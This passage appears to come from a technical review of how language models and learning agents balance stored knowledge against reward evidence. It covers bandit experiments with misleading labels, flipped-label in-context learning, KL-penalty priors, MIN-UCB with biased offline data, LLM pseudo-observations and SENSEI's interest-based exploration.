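Austin and colleagues tested what language models with fixed weights do when names and rewards conflict. They used OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3, open models with 32 billion weights each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model from Google. In each run, a model made ten choices among three options, which gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25 in the main experiment. Before each choice, the model received text listing how often it had picked each option and the average reward from each.

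The researchers set the task on the farm or in a clothing shop that recommends items to customers, or simply told the model it faced a bandit problem. The labels were random strings, words of praise or blame, descriptive names, or ranks such as "Highest Reward". They ran each condition ten times.

The table shows regret on the farm, first with helpful and then with misleading labels. UCB1 scores 0.15 throughout.

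| Labels | OLMo-3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of fields | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Ranks | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Praise or blame | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo planted the worst field almost every season when the field names were misleading. But it also did badly when the names were random strings, trying only 1.4 of the three fields on average. Its average regret across helpful and misleading names was 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from an agent that picks a field at random and never leaves it. The names therefore seem to have determined which field OLMo stayed with, rather than causing it to stop exploring.

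Qwen's results are better evidence that labels reduce exploration. It tried all three fields when their names were random strings, but an average of only 1.6 when they had helpful ranks and 2.1 when the ranks were misleading. With misleading ranks, it missed most of the available reward because it explored less.

Gemini usually tried each field once and then kept choosing the best one, as UCB1 does. The exception was the clothing shop, where the prompt described the customer's climate. In a cold climate with misleading labels, the reward was 75 for a tank top, 50 for a midweight T-shirt and 25 for a flannel shirt. Gemini's regret was 0.07 when the rewards matched the weather and 0.56 when they were reversed. In the reversed case, OLMo's regret was 0.91 and Qwen's was 0.86.

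An agent that tries the flannel shirt once and then always recommends the T-shirt has a regret of (50 + 9 × 25) / 500 = 0.55, almost exactly Gemini's score. Austin and colleagues reproduce Gemini's written reasoning from a similar run. Gemini had found that the T-shirt gave a reward of 50 and the flannel shirt 25, but it rejected the tank top as the worst choice for cold weather. On the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt suited the climate and might be better than its rewards so far.

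A Bayesian farmer with some doubt about the names would have taken the flannel shirt's poor results as evidence for the tank top. In its written reasoning, Gemini lowered its estimate for the flannel shirt but didn't question whether warm clothes do well in cold weather. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model made a choice, but here Gemini's choices were consistent with it.

In the clothing shop, Gemini beat UCB1 by 0.08 when the labels were helpful and fell short of it by 0.41 when they were misleading. Trusting the labels would therefore make it do worse than UCB1 on average if they were misleading more than about one time in six.

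### Warnings and negative rewards

Austin and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that action names might be misleading. In another version, they also told the model to explore. In a separate test without these additions, they set the rewards to −25, −50 and −75. This is the same as subtracting 100 from every reward, which leaves the differences between the options unchanged.

The table shows regret with misleading names.

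| Model and setting | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction to explore | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, farm | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, farm | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| OLMo, clothing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, clothing | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini, clothing | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The warning alone led Gemini to try all three items in every run. Adding the instruction to explore slightly raised its regret, mostly because of losses after the third turn, when it had usually tried every item. OLMo and Qwen improved much more with both the warning and the instruction than with the warning alone.

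Exploring more increases regret when the names are helpful. With the warning and the instruction, OLMo's regret on the farm with helpful names rose from 0.01 to 0.14, close to that of UCB1. The instruction largely made the model try everything instead of using the names, and did not teach it to tell good names from bad ones.

Negative rewards had a similar effect without any instruction. To test whether the sign or the size of a reward mattered, the researchers fixed a model's first choice and varied the reward for it from −2 to 2. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to try something else next when the reward was below zero, while its size had no clear effect. For Gemini, the sign mattered only in the clothing shop with real clothing names.

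Austin and colleagues suggest that models learn from text what rewards usually look like, so they treat a positive number as acceptable and a negative one as failure. If so, a yield of 25 gives a model no reason to doubt the grassland, just as it gave none to the farmer with no particular figure in mind.

The layout of the history mattered too. When Qwen received a list of all its past choices and rewards instead of a summary, its regret with misleading field names rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The summary shows a count of zero for an option the model has never chosen, but with a list the model has to detect that the option is missing.

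Many of these differences are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs. A single run in which a model stays with the worst field, rather than trying each field once, raises the average by 0.085. Two such runs would account for the apparent harm from warning Qwen on the farm. When the researchers made yields vary from turn to turn, OLMo's regret with misleading field names was 0.65 with a little variation and 0.98 with more. There is no obvious reason for the lower figure, which suggests how much chance can affect these averages. Chance could not explain a gap as large as the one between 0.01 and 0.97.

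### Flipped labels

Earlier work had suggested that large models can set aside the meanings of words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and asked them to label new ones. They then flipped the labels in the examples but still scored the answers by the usual labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would get a low score.

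With 16 examples per category, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models' scores hardly changed or fell only to about the level of guessing. The same was true of the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion weights, so size alone did not guarantee that a model would follow the flipped labels.

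The researchers also used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Large models did nearly as well with these as with normal labels, while small models did much worse. Small models seem to have depended more on what the labels meant than on the examples.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, made models worse at following flipped labels but better at learning the meaningless ones. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow flipped labels, even though this training included no flipped labels.

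These models are now several generations old, and later tests make the role of size less clear. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. After seeing eight examples with flipped labels, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the usual label to 47.4% of film reviews in one dataset and the flipped label to 52.6%. Without examples, it gave the usual label to 90.4%.

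Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override the meaning of labels, based on a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the correct label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

The other figures show that Llama stopped relying on the usual meanings without fully adopting the new ones. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so with more examples Llama might have adopted the new meanings more fully. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, including those with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, learned flipped labels on some tasks. Small models can therefore learn reversed meanings, depending on the task and the examples.

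### Evidence the model has to find

Even small models can sometimes learn flipped labels, yet a model with 32 billion weights keeps planting the arid desert because someone has called it productive grassland. One important difference is that the experimenter supplies the contrary evidence in a flipped-label test. The models that Wei and colleagues tested saw 32 contradictory examples before answering. In a bandit task, the model has to find that evidence itself by choosing an option that looks worse.

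The timing of the losses that Austin and colleagues report supports this explanation. The table below covers misleading names with the original prompt.

| Model and setting | Options tried in ten turns | Average loss per turn after the third turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, farm | 2.9 | 4 |
| Gemini, clothing | 2.2 | 24 |
| OLMo, farm | 1.1 | 48 |

Always choosing the middle option loses 25 per turn, and always choosing the worst loses 50. Qwen usually tried all the fields and then lost little, so it seems to have used the contrary evidence it found. Gemini lost about as much as it would have by staying with the middle option, and OLMo about as much as it would have by staying with the worst.

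Other differences could also contribute. A labelled example gives the right answer, while a reward gives information only about the option the model chose. All three models in the bandit task were also instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning weakened the effect of flipped labels in the older models. A better comparison would show the same model a complete record of harvests from misnamed fields and ask it to choose. If it picked the best field, its failures in the full task would come from not looking for the evidence.

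### Exploring and exploiting separately

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) ran a similar test without misleading names. They gave models a record with the same number of rewards from each of five arms and asked which arm to choose next. The arms were coloured buttons or advertisements. GPT-5-mini always picked the arm with the highest average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes, especially with longer records and closer averages.

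The models had more trouble when the best action depended on the situation. In one task, they had to choose an action, such as eating the food or leaving, based on the animals or objects in a room. Linear regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum to the data, chose correctly only about 70% of the time, and the larger GPT-5.2 did so less often. Letting GPT-4o run code made it worse on this task, although running code had helped on a task with numbers.

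To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few options from a very large set and then let UCB1 choose among the suggestions. One task was to recommend films from a list of 1,682, using real people's ratings as rewards. Over 1,000 rounds, UCB1 earned about 735 points with ten suggestions from the small model Mistral-7B, 672 with suggestions from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with films picked at random.

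They conclude that language models are useful for exploring but not that good at exploiting, particularly in larger or more complex tasks. This seems to contradict the results from the bandit with misleading names, in which Qwen used its evidence well and OLMo barely explored, but "explore" covers two different activities here. Suggesting good films uses stored knowledge to narrow a search, as people did when they combined familiar objects, whereas trying the tank top goes against stored knowledge to check whether it is right.

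A model can be good at the first activity and poor at the second, but using it only for suggestions can still exclude the best option. If it had to suggest two of the three shirts for cold weather, it would probably leave out the tank top, and UCB1 could then never try the tank top, even though it gave the highest reward.

### Language models in Little Alchemy

In Little Alchemy 2, most of what a player knows about fire, water and clay helps, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four language models play the game and compared them with the people whose choices Brändle and colleagues had analysed. Each model made 500 attempts per game, with the rules, its current elements and its past attempts in the prompt.

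| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 |

The comparison makes all the models look better than they were, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts. But it still shows a large difference between OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and the other models. o1 also repeated fewer failed combinations and gave more weight than people did to empowerment, which is how many further elements a new element could lead to. The other models gave empowerment almost no weight and mainly preferred elements they had rarely used.

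Making the models' choices more random led GPT-4o and the Llama models to try more new combinations, but did not increase the influence of empowerment. Because so few pairs work in the game, most of the additional combinations produced nothing, which made randomness alone a poor substitute for knowledge.

Pan and colleagues examined the layers of Llama-3.1-70B to find out why it neglected empowerment. In each layer, they searched for the features that best matched empowerment and how rarely the model had used an element. The best match for rarity of use was in layer 2 (r = 0.73), while the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (r = 0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choices were in the earliest layers. The researchers conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has processed empowerment.

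Disabling the empowerment feature reduced the influence of empowerment on choice even further, which suggests that the model made some use of it. The claim about timing is weaker. A model produces its answer only after the last layer, so an early feature may predict the choice just because the model prefers rarely used elements. Disabling the feature for rare use made most of the model's answers invalid, so this test doesn't show how the feature affects exploration.

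The models' training data may also have included the game's recipes, which players have published online. A model could then do well by recalling them, which would still use stored knowledge, but not general knowledge about clay and fire. A version with swapped names, like the platform game with misleading pictures, could test whether o1 detects when its knowledge is wrong.

### What scale and reasoning change

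Larger models did better in the bandit task, but most of the gain came between the two smallest. With misleading field names, Austin and colleagues found a regret of 0.78 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, 0.32 for one with 14 billion and 0.28 for one with 32 billion. The smallest model tried only 1.6 of three fields even when the names were random strings, so trusting names too much was not its only problem. In the clothing shop, the two larger models scored 0.83 and 0.86, so more than doubling the size brought no improvement.

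In the game with four buttons, reasoning helped models use evidence more than it helped them collect it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues also report in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) that longer games improved success only for models that reasoned. Models with little or no reasoning did about as well after a few tests as after many, so they largely failed to use the extra evidence.

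It is less clear how much reasoning protects a model from misleading names. Austin and colleagues limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly 100 words) but set no limit for Gemini, so Gemini's better results could come from longer reasoning, its training or other differences between the models. Gemini's reasoning about the tank top also shows that a model can use its stored knowledge to reason against running the test that would correct it.

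None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The GPT-5 models that Harris and Slivkins tested are closer in strength to those models than OLMo or Qwen, but they were not tested with misleading names. GPT-5-mini's perfect score suggests that using a short, complete record is no longer difficult for such models, but it doesn't show whether they would try an option that seems bad based on what they already know.

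Gemini did worse with more options, which is a reason for caution. When Austin and colleagues increased the number of arms in the plain bandit from three to five, Gemini's regret with misleading ranks rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Trying every arm once would account for only 0.25 of that regret if the five average rewards were evenly spaced. By the end of the game, Gemini had tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

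## Building agents that can correct their stored knowledge

A language model with fixed weights can override incorrect stored knowledge only within a single game. Many other agents keep learning as they act, and their designers choose how that learning uses prior knowledge. This choice affects whether rewards can correct the knowledge and how many mistakes the agent makes before they do.

### Where the knowledge enters

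*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts such designs by how they use earlier knowledge. That knowledge can set the agent's starting point, serve as a reference that the agent is penalized for departing from, or provide auxiliary information alongside the agent's own experience. An added reward for promising situations counts as auxiliary in this scheme, but the table lists it separately because it can fail differently from extra data. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

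| Where the knowledge enters | On the farm | How it can hinder learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy or values | First estimates of 70 for the grassland and 30 for the desert | The farmer may never try the desert |
| Penalty for leaving a prior policy | A landlord who charges for departing from the usual planting plan | The farmer keeps to the plan after learning that it is worse |
| Extra data or simulated experience | The previous owner's ledger | Old records outweigh new harvests |
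| Added reward | A yearly prize for the greenest field | The farmer works for the prize instead of the crop |

The same knowledge can be used in several ways. A ledger serves as data if the farmer averages its yields with new ones, and as a reference if the farmer is penalized for planting differently from the previous owner.

Ma and colleagues switched each role on and off in simulated robot tasks, such as handling objects and navigating a maze. They varied whether the agent started from networks trained on old data or from random ones, whether a penalty made its value estimates cautious, and whether it kept the old data. Each choice helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The effect of the penalty also depended on whether the agent kept the old data, so a designer can't settle these choices one at a time.

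### Starting from a prior policy

Starting values constrain an agent least, because nothing pulls it back towards them once rewards arrive. But they also affect which rewards the agent sees. If a policy gives the better action a probability of one in 1,000, the agent will need 1,000 attempts on average to try it once. Meanwhile, moderate rewards from the usual action may lower that probability further, which is another example of the sampling trap.

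A language model can itself be the starting policy if its designers keep training its weights on rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that such training lowered the regret of Gemma2 2B, a small Google model with 2 billion weights, in bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms. In a film recommendation task, models that learned only from their input barely matched random choice, but the trained model did about as well as a UCB algorithm. Unlike a lesson in the prompt, this kind of correction can last beyond one game.

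### Paying to leave the prior policy

Sometimes a designer wants the prior to keep its influence throughout learning. A common method is to have the agent maximize its average reward minus a penalty that grows as its policy π moves away from the prior policy π₀:

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here r(a) is the average reward of action a. The second sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same. The weight β sets how large the penalty is when they differ. Raising it makes choices follow rewards less closely, which is the opposite of what raising β does in the softmax rule.

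At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action that the prior allows. Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the prior treats all actions alike, this is the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 1/β.

Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth 1, and the prior policy chooses the worthless one 90% of the time. With β = 1, the better action has a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27 and the worthless one has a weight of 0.9, so the probability of choosing the better action is 0.27/1.17 = 0.23. With β = 0.2, the better action's weight is 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8 and its probability is 0.94. The table also shows what happens when the better action's prior probability is close to zero.

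| β | Better action, if the prior gives it 10% | Better action, if the prior gives it 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | 0.96 |

If the prior gives an action a probability of zero, no positive β can bring it back.

The formula doesn't account for how much experience the agent has. An agent with β = 1 that has tried both actions a million times, and knows exactly what they are worth, will still choose the worthless one 77% of the time. Experience improves the agent's estimates of r(a), but the trade-off between reward and staying close to the prior is fixed by β, which the designer sets before the agent receives any reward. The Bayesian farmer, by contrast, gave the names less weight after every harvest.

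The same resistance to change is useful when the reward is wrong. Suppose the prior chooses the better action 90% of the time, but a faulty measure of reward rates the other action 1 point higher. The agent then chooses the worse action with probability 0.23 when β = 1 and 0.94 when β = 0.2. According to Ma and colleagues, dropping the penalty during training improves a language model's reasoning when a program can check the answers, but the penalty is essential when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. Without it, the language model can find answers that score well without being better.

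### Letting the penalty change

One solution is to lower β as training goes on. If β = 1/n in round n, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(n·r(a)), so the reward term grows with each round, much as evidence accumulates in Bayes' rule. In the example, the probability of the better action rises from 0.23 in the first round to 0.45 in the second and 0.94 in the fifth.

Another solution is to keep β the same but periodically replace the prior policy with the agent's current policy. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e, or about 2.7. After five rounds, the probability of that action is again 0.94.

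Ma and colleagues point out that existing methods of both kinds usually weaken the prior on a schedule fixed in advance. Such a schedule weakens a good prior as fast as a bad one, and if the reward is faulty, it gradually removes the prior's protection against the fault. They argue that agents should use their experience to judge the prior as well as to learn the task. For example, β could fall when the prior's predictions turn out badly and stay high otherwise.

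This requires the prior to make predictions. A policy specifies actions but doesn't predict how much reward they will bring, so a poor reward isn't necessarily evidence against it. Ma and colleagues list some partial tools, including methods that adjust how much old data an agent replays according to how relevant it seems. They acknowledge that there is no general tool yet for measuring whether a prior still helps, and they argue for building one but don't test a complete system.

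### Old records and the size of their error

Extra data can be as hard to overcome as a penalty. Suppose the previous owner's ledger has 20 harvests from each field, averaging 70 for the grassland and 30 for the desert, but the grassland now yields 25 and the desert 75. A farmer who pools old and new harvests and always plants the field with the higher average will plant the grassland 161 times before its average drops below the desert's 30.

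Ideally, the farmer would do better than someone who ignores the ledger and uses UCB when the ledger is accurate, and no worse when it is wrong. Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that no method can guarantee both without some knowledge of how wrong the ledger might be.

The proof compares two cases with identical old data. Suppose two farms have ledgers that show the grassland as slightly better than the desert. The first farm's ledger is still right, but on the second farm the desert is now better. To benefit from the ledger on the first farm, a farmer must rarely plant the desert there. The few desert harvests are then too noisy to show which farm it is, so the same farmer will also rarely plant the desert on the second farm. The resulting loss grows faster than the square root of the number of seasons, while UCB's loss grows roughly as that square root at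 worst. This is true even if the ledger has infinitely many entries.

The result rules out a guarantee for every case, but an agent can still do better on average. A farmer who knows that ledgers are right on nine farms out of ten may reasonably accept the risk of relying on one. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar result for identifying the best option in as few trials as possible.

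Cheung and Lyu show that the farmer can have both benefits with one more piece of information, a limit V on how far each field's old average can be from its current one. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two optimistic estimates for each field:

1. The average of the farmer's own harvests, plus a margin for chance.
2. The average of all harvests, old and new, plus a smaller margin for chance and a correction for possible error in the old ones. The correction is V multiplied by the old harvests' share of the total.

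The algorithm takes the lower of the two estimates for each field, then plants the field where this number is highest. If V is large, the second estimate is usually higher, so the algorithm ignores the ledger.

The table shows this calculation for the desert, using a margin of 60/√n for n harvests. The ledger has 96 desert harvests averaging 30, and the farmer has added four.

| Average of the farmer's four harvests | V | Estimate from own harvests | Estimate with the ledger | Estimate used |
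|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 65 | 46 | 46 |
| 35 | 40 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| 75 | 50 | 105 | 86 | 86 |
| 75 | 10 | 105 | 47 | 47 |

In the first row, the ledger lets the farmer rule out the desert much sooner if another field yields 50. In the third row, the ledger is wrong by 45, but V allows for this, so the estimate stays above the desert's true average of 75. In the last row, V is too small, so the farmer concludes that the desert yields at most 47 and may abandon it for a field that yields 50.

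The saving also depends on V. For a worse option that falls short of the best by Δ, and for which the ledger has S entries, the regret saved is roughly

S × Δ × (1 − ω/Δ)²

as long as ω, which is V plus the old average minus the current one, is smaller than Δ. The total saving can't exceed what UCB would have lost on that option. If the ledger is accurate and the farmer knows it, ω is zero and the saving is largest. If the ledger is accurate but V is half of Δ, the saving drops to a quarter. If V is as large as Δ, an accurate ledger saves nothing. An error can even help if the ledger makes a bad field look worse than it is, because the farmer rules that field out sooner.

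In simulations with four options, 10,000 old samples of each and 10,000 new choices, MIN-UCB beat UCB when V was small and matched it when V was large. The simulations gave MIN-UCB a correct V, but in practice someone has to find one. The proof implies that the farmer can't learn it from the new harvests and still keep both guarantees. So an arbiter that tracks reliability can't be guaranteed to benefit from good names without ever doing worse because of bad ones, though it may detect wrong names quickly in many cases.

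### Warm starts that usually help

Despite this limit, experiments often find that starting with old data is worthwhile. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024), the old data recorded which of two options a rater had preferred, and even a small amount of data from a mediocre rater reduced regret considerably. The data were simulated, though, and a mediocre rater's errors differ from those of misleading names, because a rater who is right more often than not still provides useful information, while names that reverse the truth mislead every time.

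*ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that sends each query to one of several language models while keeping to a budget. Starting the system with earlier data reduced average regret at every budget level, mostly early on. It also prevented runs with more than twice the typical regret, which the study classed as disasters. The versions with and without this data also differed in how much they explored, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

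Both versions reduce the weight of old observations by 0.3% at each step. After 1,000 steps, an observation has about 5% of its original weight, and the same discount reduces the influence of a wrong prior. According to *ParetoBandit*, designers can leave out the earlier data without losing long-run performance, and the early gains require a prior that points in the right direction.

### Guesses from a language model

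A designer without old records can ask a language model to guess what they would have shown. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict the rewards of the options that a bandit algorithm had not chosen. The algorithm, LinUCB, estimates each option's reward from features of the situation and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It counted each prediction as a fraction w of a real observation.

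In one version, this fraction depended on the language model's recent accuracy:

w = 0.3 × exp(−10E)

E is a running average of the squared error in its predictions for options the algorithm chose. This is a simple form of arbitration by reliability, applied here to stored semantic knowledge. Other versions kept w at 0.1.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In one, the algorithm recommended one of five news articles to a reader and earned a point for a click. In the other, it decided whether to eat a mushroom. Eating a poisonous one lost it 35 points, while eating an edible one or leaving a poisonous one earned it 5. The table shows total regret after 100 choices.

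| Version | News | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32 | 265 |
| Asked what reward each option would have given, w = 0.1 | 35 | 295 |
| Same question with more detail about past mushrooms, w = 0.1 | not tested | 365 |
| Asked how likely the reader was to click, w = 0.1 | 26 | not tested |
| Asked how likely the reader was to click, w based on error | 33 | not tested |

Asking the model directly about clicks turned a small loss into a 19% gain. The general question about rewards led to cautious, middling predictions. For the mushrooms, the model's predictions for the same action switched between −35 and 5 from one round to the next. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few clicks could be due to chance.

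It is unclear why the error-based weight, w, did worse. Pershin and colleagues think it fell too low, ending below 0.02, which removed almost all of a useful adviser's influence. But they also report that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which would put w between 0.13 and 0.18, above the fixed weight of 0.1. E would have to reach about 0.27 for w to fall to 0.02.

A low E is also weak evidence that the model has useful knowledge. About 38% of rounds included an article that the reader clicked, so a random article had roughly an 8% chance of a click. A predictor that gave every article an 8% chance would have an average squared error of about 0.07 without using any information about the reader. An arbiter needs a measure of how well a source distinguishes good options from bad ones, and a small average error doesn't provide that.

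Another problem is that the algorithm treats repeated guesses as new evidence. In similar situations, 100 predictions with w = 0.1 reduce its uncertainty about an option as much as ten real trials would, and so shrink the bonus for trying it. If the guesses all underestimate an option, the uncertainty around that low estimate shrinks even though the option has never been tried. One remedy is to count the guesses only once, at the start. Another is to calculate a separate estimate without them, as LOLA does. Pershin and colleagues describe LOLA as an earlier method that uses a fixed number of imaginary observations and, like MIN-UCB, takes the lower of two optimistic estimates.

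### Rewards for what looks interesting

In many tasks, an agent has to do several things correctly before it gets any reward, so a bandit algorithm's estimates about single choices help little. Stored knowledge can instead provide small rewards along the way. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge which situations were worth reaching.

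SENSEI works as follows:

1. An agent explores without a task and collects images.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of these images and says which is more interesting.
3. A smaller network learns to give each image a score that matches these judgements.
4. A new agent explores with this score as a reward. It also learns a model of the environment, including which situations will score highly.

The agent also receives a reward for gaining information. Several networks, all trained on the agent's experience, predict what will happen next. They disagree most in unfamiliar situations, and their disagreement shrinks as the agent learns. The total reward for exploring is

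r = r_interest + c × r_disagreement

where c is small in dull situations and larger once the interest score passes a threshold based on recent scores. An agent in an empty room is therefore mainly drawn to the key. Once it reaches the key, it has more reason to try something new there, such as picking it up.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested the agent with only the interest score, without the second reward. In one dungeon game, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest. It often took the key to the chest, then stayed near it without opening it. GPT-4 had rated standing by the chest with a key as interesting, and opening the chest ended the game. If each step there earned 1 point and 200 steps remained, the agent would lose out on 200 points by opening the chest. In another game, the agent often picked up the key but didn't explore enough to find the door.

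GPT-4's knowledge was correct, since keys and chests do matter in these games. The agent got stuck because the score rewarded it for being near something useful, even when it made no progress. Adding a reward for information gave it an incentive to find out what the chest would do.

While exploring, the agent with both rewards completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore, an agent rewarded only for disagreement. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, it also handled most objects more often, while Plan2Explore mostly stretched its arm. The robot results come from only three runs per method. When GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk instead of receiving one from the researchers, the agent interacted with the objects about as often.

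The researchers then gave agents the actual tasks in the dungeon games. Agents that started with SENSEI's model of the environment learned faster than those that started from scratch, and in the game with the locked door they needed about a hundredth as many steps as a standard model-free algorithm.

SENSEI doesn't measure whether GPT-4's judgements are good. If GPT-4 rated a useless object as highly interesting, the interest score would keep drawing the agent back after the disagreement had faded. The damage is limited because the score guides only exploration, and the agent later learns the task from the task's own reward. A wrong judgement would leave the agent with less useful experience but wouldn't change its goal. The navigation agents with a reliability rule lack this safeguard, because their bonus for doorways stays in place throughout. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*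 (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar design.

### Agents that learned with the words hidden

Earlier agents often gained little from the meaning of words. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) trained an agent on 12 text adventure games, in which the player reads descriptions and chooses commands such as "move rug". In one condition, each description and command was replaced with its own fixed list of random numbers. The agent could still recognize a description it had seen before, but two texts that differed by one word now had unrelated numbers.

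The agent with hidden words scored an average of 25% of the available points, and the agent with normal text scored 21%. In one game, hiding the words nearly doubled the score, from 26.5 to 51.9. When the researchers instead kept the commands readable but cut each description down to the location's name, the average score fell to 12%. Telling situations apart therefore mattered more to the score than understanding them.

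Yao and colleagues explain that the agent could succeed by memorizing the value of each command in each situation, because it played the same game repeatedly and chose from a short list of commands that would work. When the researchers varied the random events between games, both agents scored about 17%.

Memorizing helped less when agents moved to a new game. Agents trained on *Zork I* kept their way of representing text and then learned *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. An agent that had also practised identifying the command that led from one description to the next scored about 1 point out of 7. The agent with hidden words scored about 0.3. The ordinary agent scored even lower, possibly because it had fitted its representations too closely to the first game's rewards.

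In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in agents that used language to explore. One agent, L-AMIGo, had a teacher network that set goals in words, such as "go to the red door". Another, L-NovelD, received a bonus for reaching situations with unfamiliar descriptions. Across 13 tasks, the two agents outperformed versions without language by 47% and 85%.

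The researchers then replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, and both agents still did well. The messages' meaning improved L-AMIGo's performance by 32% but made no reliable difference to L-NovelD. Most of the benefit came from how messages group situations. "You opened the door" covers every time the agent opens it, wherever the agent is standing, and an arbitrary number can do the same.

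These results are weaker evidence about stored semantic knowledge than they seem. The text adventure agent learned to read only from the game's rewards, so it started with no knowledge of what a rug or a trapdoor is for. Hiding the words removed the similarities between texts, but the agent had no general knowledge to lose.

Since then, designers have begun to build agents around models already trained on huge amounts of text. SENSEI's exploration depended on GPT-4's stored knowledge that keys open things, and Qwen3 explored less in the bandit task when the options were named after ranks. Hiding the words from such agents removes expectations they actually have, which can help or hurt their performance. The agents may also get only one attempt at a task, so they have no chance to memorize it.

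### Checking a language model against a learned one

A language agent that plans several steps ahead also needs to predict what its actions will do. If it wrongly expects a door to open and doesn't check, it may plan its next steps as if the door were open. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested whether a small network that had learned the effects of actions could catch such mistakes.

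The tasks consist of steps that depend on each other, such as the stages of a workflow or a repair. Each step has a status, such as pending, completed or failed. The small network is a task model because it learns from recorded transitions how actions change these statuses. The language model provides general knowledge about goals and which actions make sense.

Before each action, the small network gives the language model the likely results of several options. The language model chooses one and predicts which statuses will change. The system then measures agreement by dividing the number of changes both models predict by the number that at least one predicts. If the language model predicts changes to steps A and B, and the network predicts changes to B and C, the agreement is 1/3. The language model has to reconsider when agreement is low, and the system treats the action as riskier when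 agreement is moderate.

Song and Cai ran their main comparison on a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini's behaviour, including how often it made and corrected mistakes.

| Planner | Success rate | Wrongly predicted statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Language agent that replans after each step | 66.8% | 20.5% |
| Best planner using only the learned network | 62.5% | 6.0% |
| Both combined | 83.8% | 7.9% |

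The network predicted better than the language agent but was worse at completing tasks. Oddly, the network's accuracy hardly affected how well the two performed together. In a separate comparison, the combination's success rate was 77.7% with a network that was 70% accurate and 76.9% with one that was 99.5% accurate. Perhaps any second opinion prompts useful corrections, but the result may also reflect the program's assumptions about how often corrections succeed.

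The benefit was smaller in tests with the real GPT-4o-mini, which showed that better predictions don't always lead to much better decisions. In one set of runs on the same four types of task, the language agent and the combined system both succeeded every time, although the combination reduced wrong predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more text. In another test on one of these types, success rose from 75.5% to 79.5%. On a different task that involved following links between facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, even though about 80% of the combined system's predictions were still wrong.

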